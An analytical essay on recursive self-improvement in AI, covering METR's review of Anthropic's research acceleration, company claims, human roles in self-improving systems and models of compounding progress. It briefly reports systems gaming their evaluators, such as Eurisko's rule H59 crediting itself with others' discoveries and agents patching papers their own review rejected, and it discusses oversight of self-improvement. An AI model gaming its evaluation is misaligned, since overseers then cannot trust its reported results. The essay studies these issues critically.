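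METR already allows for some of this, since it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80 percent figure refers to October 2026. Both accounts could be right if the boost from reasoning training faded while the help from Claude grew. But nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line since the change, so one effect would have had to replace the other without much of a visible bump. That is possible, but a bit too convenient to accept without evidence.

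Most of the evidence that might settle the matter is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster, which is plausible because a measurement showing which research methods work would be valuable to a competitor. But the removal means that outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

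Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists most of these limitations and still considers the central finding significant. That seems right, because even the low estimates are above 1 and METR saw data that no other outsider had seen. The finding is good evidence that progress at Anthropic sped up, weaker evidence that AI was the main cause, and no evidence that Claude could do the work alone.

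It is also unclear whether the speed-up compounds. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But Globaia cites writers at Scheme who note that a one-time jump fits METR's data just as well as a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. A company that doubles its pace and then holds it steady has improved a great deal, but has not shown the acceleration that Good predicted.

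### Anthropic's threshold

The estimate mattered to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) summarises the two conditions for meeting it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

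Anthropic's public risk report of August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. The private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the overall speed-up was plausibly above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

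The public statement was accurate, but it falsely suggested that the models were far from the threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic warned in a filing for its planned stock offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that the company had already met it.

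Under the policy, expecting the acceleration is enough to meet the threshold. This makes sense for a safety policy, because a company that waits until it is certain of the acceleration may be too late to prepare. But meeting the threshold would not prove that AI has already doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. The threshold also does not measure autonomy, since a company could meet it with people directing every project.

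### OpenAI and MiniMax

OpenAI's claim is worded more boldly but is less specific. DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the company as writing, "We also see early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems." If RSI means that gains help produce further gains, this is true and has been for some time. AlphaEvolve's 1 percent reduction in Gemini's training time would count as an early sign. If RSI means that a model builds its successor without people, evidence that models help with research would not be enough to support the claim.

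The programmer Willison (2026) was amused to find two OpenAI publications about "RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on the same day, one of which did not spell out the abbreviation. He suggested that RSI was the company's "new AGI". The comparison is unflattering because companies have long defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, in different ways.

The Chinese company MiniMax has used the term "self-evolution" for its own models. The term could describe a system that only rewrites the scaffold around a frozen model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Readers cannot tell from the term alone which parts MiniMax's models changed, who wrote the evaluator, or how a run without those changes performed.

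### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind made the most cautious claim of the leading companies. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) lists "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration" as its first finding on AI research. The second is that AI is automating some components of the work but "humans remain involved".

The two findings are consistent. In the worked example above, AI wrote 80 percent of the code but the team became only 14 percent faster, because it spent most of its time on tasks other than writing code.

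*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in their faster release. AI systems now help the company's researchers design networks, adjust settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself, and said that people would keep overseeing it.

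The two accounts could both be true. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster. AI could also be a major source of improvement while the overall pace stays the same, if other sources are contributing less. The October report covers only Argon, so Kavukcuoglu may have been referring mostly to the other models. Or Google may have described the same work differently to suit each audience.

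### Who benefits from which claim

Fortune put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion when the June essay appeared, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported in November that the offering could be the largest ever. Investors would presumably pay more for a company whose product speeds up its own development. Other companies saw an opportunity too, and Sakana AI, which makes the AI Scientist, launched an "RSI Lab" soon after the essay.

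Anthropic also had reasons to play the acceleration down. Reaching its own threshold brings more scrutiny, and speeding up is awkward for a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. The careful "not yet by a factor of 2" in August fits these reasons better than a wish to attract investors. Google's incentives are also mixed. It has competing models to sell, but a finding of no significant acceleration makes it easier to argue that a new model is safe to release.

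METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on the companies for access and free use of their models. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Partway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it split its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR disclosed all of this, which is a good reason to trust it, but a review that depends on this kind of access is much weaker than an audit.

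The outside commentators have less money at stake, but their reputations are at stake too. Globaia reports that the members of the AI Futures Project, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, used METR's figures to update their forecasts and now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Fast progress makes their earlier scenario look prescient. This doesn't make them wrong, and they call the new analysis highly preliminary.

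The companies at least agree that people should stay involved. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that, given the uncertainty about whether AI systems will do what people intend, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would not cross a limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

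Kaplan sees advantages in measuring pretraining loss but also several drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. If nostalgebraist is right that this later stage sped up Anthropic's progress, a limit based on loss alone would have missed the speedup.

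## How the human share differs from case to case, and whether it counts against the claims

People have been involved in every self-improving system so far, but their role varies widely between systems. The table below divides each of eleven cases into the same seven parts as the spam filter that tuned its own threshold. "Human" means people fixed the part and the system could not change it. "Machine" means the system produced it, within rules people wrote. "Shared" means both contributed.

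| Case | Evaluator | Task data | Search space | Proposer | Acceptance rule | Resources and stopping point | Choice of results to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers player, 1959 | Human | Machine | Human | Shared | Human | Human | Human |
| Eurisko, 1981 | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Human | Human |
| Koza's electrical filter, 1996 | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human |
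| Gödel machine, 2003 (a design, never completed) | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Human | – |
| Zoph and Le's architecture search, 2016 | Human | Human | Human | Shared | Human | Human | Human |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Human | Machine | Human | Shared | Human | Human | Human |
| R-Zero, 2025 | Shared | Machine | Human | Shared | Human | Human | Human |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Human | Human | Human | Shared | Human | Human | Human |
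| AI Scientist-v2, 2025 | Shared | Shared | Human | Shared | Shared | Human | Human |
| Hyperagents, 2026 | Human | Human | Shared | Shared | Human | Human | Human |
| Model development at AI companies, 2026 | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Human | Human |

Some cells are debatable. Systems that use a frozen language model as the proposer count as shared, even though the model is as fixed as the spam filter's coin, because they add their own earlier results to the model's input. Samuel's program and AlphaZero count as shared because the lookahead that corrects each program's judgement relies on that same judgement.

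The columns show no steady transfer from people to machines. Eurisko's row from 1981 is identical to the AI companies' row from 2026, partly because "shared" covers anything from a small contribution to a nearly complete one. But most of what machines have taken over since the 1950s belongs to the target, the thing the loop improves, which isn't one of the seven parts. Programs have gone from learning weights to designing networks and rewriting their own scaffolds.

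Of the seven parts, the proposer has changed the most. Koza's random operators contained no knowledge of circuits, whereas a language model uses extensive knowledge of programming in every change it proposes. Programs can also produce their own task data when the answers are easy to check, but Samuel's program already did this in 1959.

People have never handed evaluation over entirely to machines, and sharing it with them has often caused trouble. Eurisko's rule H59 credited itself with other rules' discoveries, and in R-Zero the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 71 to 42 percent. Liu and colleagues sort feedback into human guidance, direct signals from the environment, judgments by AI, and feedback whose criteria change with experience. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a web page that lists recent systems, includes some that may rewrite the entire agent, although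 an ordinary task benchmark still scores the result.

People set the total budget in every case and chose what to publish in every case that produced results. The AI Scientist could write whole papers, but people picked the ones that reviewers saw.

A machine can achieve a lot even when its row in the table is full of "human". The table records who supplied the parts of the search, and a search can find something that nobody put in. Koza's filter and the spam filter would have the same row, but Koza's run rediscovered a patented circuit, while the spam filter's run chose one number out of 21.

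### Five measures and their blind spots

| Measure | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| List the fixed parts | The hyperagents' evaluator, data, model and budget | How much each part matters |
| Compare with random choice | Random network designs that nearly matched DARTS | Everything both searches share, such as the operations and the training recipe |
| Freeze the improver | A hyperagent that scored 0.213 instead of 0.372 on the robot task | Human parts that are present in both runs |
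| Move the system to a new domain | The Darwin Gödel Machine's complete failure at reviewing papers | Human parts that work in every domain, such as the pretrained model |
| Count human interventions | Lenat's morning checks, perhaps a hundred of them | How much each intervention mattered, and any that nobody recorded |

Listing the fixed parts is the easiest way to describe the human share, but the list is also the easiest description to misread, because each part is one entry however much it affects the results. One rewritten prompt took the Darwin Gödel Machine from failure to a respectable score on paper review, while removing the instruction to write mathematics hardly affected R-Zero.

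Moving a system to a new setting can also show that it learned something narrower than its scores suggest. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a simulated robot that runs on a frozen language model and may change only the text the model reads. Its gains carried over to other tasks, but with a fixed budget of requests, it mainly learned to use fewer of them. That ties the text to the particular software that carries out the requests.

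Freezing the improver shows whether letting it change helps over a full run, but not whether the later improver is better. Suppose a system goes from 40 to 70 points in ten rounds, while a copy with a frozen improver reaches 60. The first system may have become better at improving, or it may have made one lucky change in the second round that made later gains easier. An improvement@k comparison, with the original and later improvers both starting from the 40-point system, would distinguish these explanations. If both reach 55, the later improver has no advantage.

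Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call this a swap test in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. To check how often researchers run one, they read 114 studies in full, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 made some related comparison, but only four started an earlier and a later improver from the same system with the same budget.

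The audit also bears on human steering, because without complete reruns of the loop, readers can't tell a reliable loop from a lucky one, or from the best of several that the researchers tried. Only 22 percent of the 90 studies evaluated two or more complete reruns, while 60 percent tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in choosing changes. (When a person coded a random sample by hand, the figures were 14 and 45 percent.) Chen, Zhu and Zheng add that running the same system again with a different evaluation seed doesn't replace a rerun, because it measures noise in the test, not in the loop.

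### Why nobody can give a percentage

Even good ablations don't produce a split like Lenat's 60/40, because the shares they measure can add up to more than 100 percent. On paper review, the full hyperagent scored 0.710. It scored 0.0 with its improver frozen, and also 0.0 without the archive, which people designed. By this measure, the system's own changes to its improver account for 100 percent of the score, and so does the human-designed archive.

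The Shapley value, from game theory, is a standard way of dividing credit in such cases. It adds the parts one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes when it is added. If a result needs two parts and is zero when either is missing, each gets half the credit, so the human share would be 50 percent if one of them is human. But the hyperagent also needed an evaluator and a language model. If we list those separately and assume that each was essential, there are four parts, three of them human, and the human share rises to 75 percent even though the system is the same.

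The answer also depends on what replaces a missing part. A system does nothing if its language model is removed, while replacing the model with an older one may lower the score by only a few points. A percentage can therefore describe the contribution of one part in one experiment, with a stated replacement, but not the human share of a whole system.

### Does "self" mislead?

Sceptics point to the work that people still do. In Der Spiegel (2026), a critic named Yang argues that a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence, and would break that goal into smaller tasks by itself. People still decide which code today's models should improve. Yang also objects that AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results. The article gives the example that Anthropic's developers must check AI-written code line by line. That was out of date or exaggerated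 by the autumn, when automatic monitors were overseeing most of the individual steps at Anthropic. But people still approved the results, so a weaker form of the objection still holds.

Even Yang's ideal system gets its goal from a person, so a goal set by a person can't be enough to rule out self-improvement. The disagreement is about the human role in the steps between the goal and the result.

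Two works from 2019 on the other side draw on the history of AI. In the essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power, especially search and learning, eventually outperform methods based on people's knowledge of a subject. Sutton's examples include chess, Go and speech recognition. Jeff Clune, who later helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine, noted that learned parts of AI systems keep replacing hand-designed ones. Clune proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would learn the network architecture, the learning algorithm and the training environments.

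Later work supports the idea that programs can replace the hand-made parts of AI systems. Programs have found good network designs and a learning rule that beats the best handwritten ones, and R-Zero's Challenger writes the system's training questions. It is reasonable to expect programs to replace more hand-made parts.

But the evaluator is not on Clune's list, although a training environment usually includes some kind of reward. Sutton's lesson, too, is about which methods people should build, and people still have to choose what the methods are for. We can also expect the goal to differ from the other parts. A learned feature replaces a handwritten one when it gets a better score, but choosing between two goals this way requires a further standard for scoring them, which someone has to supply. The Gödel machine has the same difficulty, since it may replace its goal only if the new goal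 meets the standard set by the old one.

A better defence of the word "self" is that no learner chooses all of its own parts. A mathematician did not design her brain, invent most of her notation or decide what counts as a proof, and other people check her work. We still say she taught herself topology if she learned it from books without a teacher. Outside evaluators are a normal and useful part of human research.

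The comparison fails when one of those parts is wrong. A mathematician can decide that a question is not worth answering and work on something else. The hyperagents could not replace a bad evaluator, and the agents in the shadow evaluations kept patching papers that their own review step would not recommend. A system can therefore fairly be said to have improved itself if it produced the changes that raised its score, but calling the process autonomous is misleading if people chose the problem, defined the score and selected the results. Whether the process is recursive is a separate question.

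### The five levels of "the last AI built by humans"

A paper from September 2026 has a title that suggests people will soon have nothing left to do. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises *The Last AI Built by Humans*, by 35 researchers, some of them from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. The paper sorts self-improving AI into five levels:

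- **Level 1:** AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
- **Level 2:** AI diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
- **Levels 3 and 4:** AI takes over decisions about what the model learns next and how it adapts after deployment.
- **Level 5:** AI can redesign the improvement process itself.

Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes development at the lower levels as still largely human-led. The 35 researchers placed 75.4 percent of 491 papers at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9 percent, or about 29 papers, at Level 5.

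Level 5 is less radical than the title suggests. According to The Rundown AI, people may still set the objectives, protect the evaluations, grant resources and veto releases at that level. People supplied largely the same parts in the eleven cases in the table. By this description, the hyperagents seem to qualify for Level 5, since they can rewrite their whole improver.

A high level also doesn't guarantee improvement, because a system may make its improvement process worse by redesigning it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) avoids this problem with a scale of evidence from L0 to L3. At L2, a system's changes to its own improvement process persist and govern later updates. L3 requires a controlled test in which the revised process does better. The scale records human involvement separately, so a system with a lot of human help can still reach L3.

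L3 is the highest grade on that scale, but the study of the simulated robot uses a third scale, on which L3 means only that gains carry over to other tasks. The robot reached L3 on this third scale and also made one change to how it improves, but the benefit was not clear over repeated runs, and the study found no verified recursive gain.

### Compounding with people in the loop

Good imagined people dropping out before the intelligence explosion began. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) gives a mathematical model in which they don't have to. The model treats the whole research process as the thing that improves, including the researchers, the computers and the procedures for testing new models. Its main result concerns the number

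R = χa / σ

Here *a* is the recursive gain, which measures how strongly better AI would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. χ (chi) is the fraction of this gain that survives testing, integration and training and reaches the next system. σ (sigma) measures how quickly research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R is above 1, and its effects fade if R is below 1.

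Burtsev calls χ "operational closure". It differs from loop closure, which is about how little people review. χ can be high in a process that involves many people if they test and adopt good ideas efficiently, and it can be low in a highly autonomous process if most of the output fails testing or never reaches the next model.

For example, one of Burtsev's scenarios starts with χ = 0.5, *a* = 3 and σ = 2. The other two rows in this table change only χ, using made-up values. The last column tracks a single extra gain of 1 through five cycles.

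| Research process | χ | R | Effect after five cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review slowly, and half the potential gain is lost | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| People review quickly, and most of it gets through | 0.8 | 1.20 | 2.49 |
| No people, but most changes turn out to be useless | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

Only the process with fast human reviewers compounds. Removing people would help if they were the main bottleneck and the system's own checks were as good as theirs. Otherwise, removing them could make things worse. Burtsev also notes that human review can become a tighter limit as the volume of work grows, so the case in the second row would be hard to maintain if AI produced ten times as many ideas to check.

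In this model, more computing power or staff can speed up research without changing R, because they speed up both the gains and the rate at which research gets harder. So R could be above or below 1 at Anthropic even if progress there doubled, as METR estimated. Progress can also accelerate a good deal without compounding. In Burtsev's weakest scenario, R never reaches 1, but the feedback still shortens the time to human-level AI from 24 years to about 21.

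Companies can also reach the threshold together when none has reached it alone. Suppose three companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.2 from each of the other two through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Their combined R is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1. A company could then truthfully say that its own research does not compound, even though the industry's does.

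Compounding can end, because in the model σ rises as the current approach to AI nears its limits. With the starting values in the table's first row, χ at first grows faster than σ, so R climbs from 0.75 to about 1.06. It then falls back to about 0.75 by the time AI reaches human level. A new scientific idea could raise the limits and start another period of compounding.

The model's weakness is that nobody has measured *a*, χ or σ. Burtsev chose their values to illustrate different outcomes and took the 24-year baseline from surveys of experts, so the dates should not be read as forecasts. The model still shows that improvement can compound while people remain involved. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) similarly expect the effects to be largest if AI research is fully automated, but say that recursive improvement can take many forms,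 such as AI producing better training data for the next model. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic considers it most likely that AI will continue to accelerate software engineering while people keep control of model research.

### When changes to a scaffold run out

Burtsev's σ measures how quickly progress gets harder, and a related result says something about when it must stop. In September 2026 Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, studied agents that revise code again and again. If the quality of the code starts at V₀ and cannot exceed a ceiling B, then the gains η₁, η₂ and so on must satisfy

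η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

An agent that starts at 0.40 with a ceiling of 0.90 has 0.50 left to gain, so at most 50 of its rounds can add 0.01 or more. If the set of changes the agent can reach stays fixed, its gains must therefore shrink towards zero. The set has to keep growing to avoid this, and even that is not enough if each addition is worth less than the one before.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues admit that their mathematics is simple. More interestingly, they suggest that an agent can enlarge the set of changes it can reach while its language model stays frozen. For example, an agent might write a script for running tests in isolation and reuse it later to check changes that it could not check before. A frozen model would then guarantee that improvement eventually reaches a ceiling, but not that the gains shrink steadily on the way there. An auditor who checks only whether a company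 has retrained its model would miss such changes to the scaffold.

They assume that each frozen model has a ceiling that no scaffold can raise. STOP gives this some support, since its loop improved results with GPT-4 but made them worse on average with GPT-3.5. But what counts as a frozen model is less clear if the scaffold can train or call other models. An agent that uses a frozen model to build a better one, and then hands the work to it, gets past the ceiling without changing the original model's weights.

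The evidence so far can't settle the matter. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave agents four rounds to fix each of 55 software problems, the gains shrank towards zero, but the problems left over were also the hardest. In 401 real programming sessions, each successive commit (a saved set of changes) tended to alter less code. The same was true of 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed, so people's revisions shrink too. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe, but have not run, the decisive experiment, which would keep the model fixed, add abilities to the scaffold one at a time, and measure whether the agent can solve problems it had failed to solve in many earlier attempts.

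### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

In *Lossy self-improvement*, an early 2026 essay in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to building their successors but doubts that this will lead to an intelligence explosion. He argues that recursive self-improvement needs a loop that is closed, amplifies its own gains, and keeps running without losing efficiency. Friction weakens all three, so he expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

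The first source of friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers balance many goals at once and get many ideas to work together. Lambert remembers similar excitement about automated machine learning during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, and says it never changed his job. He also expects diminishing returns from adding more agents, because copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas and few people could think of 300 useful tasks for them every day. Finally, people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

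Later evidence supports much of this. Two models in TasteVal became less than half as efficient when they could no longer see their scores. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested 30 agents from one family of models. Most of the agents failed on 23 of the 55 problems, and all 30 failed on some of those. A vote would have helped much only if the agents had different weaknesses, as agents from other companies might have had.

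Lambert's doubts about new discoveries look weaker. He worried that AI would be excellent at making small improvements but would not produce the major new ideas the field needs. Genewein and colleagues mention a 2026 proof by AI that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. A result like that takes more than a series of small improvements. But mathematics has unusually good evaluators, and Lambert was thinking of new approaches to AI, which may take years to prove their worth.

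The friction that Lambert describes would lower χ or raise σ in Burtsev's model. Stopping AI from speeding up research at all would take a lot of friction, but preventing compounding would take only enough to keep R below 1. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed does not refute Lambert, because he expected 2026 to "feel like a huge step". It would count against him if the speed then doubled twice more without a matching increase in computing power or staff.
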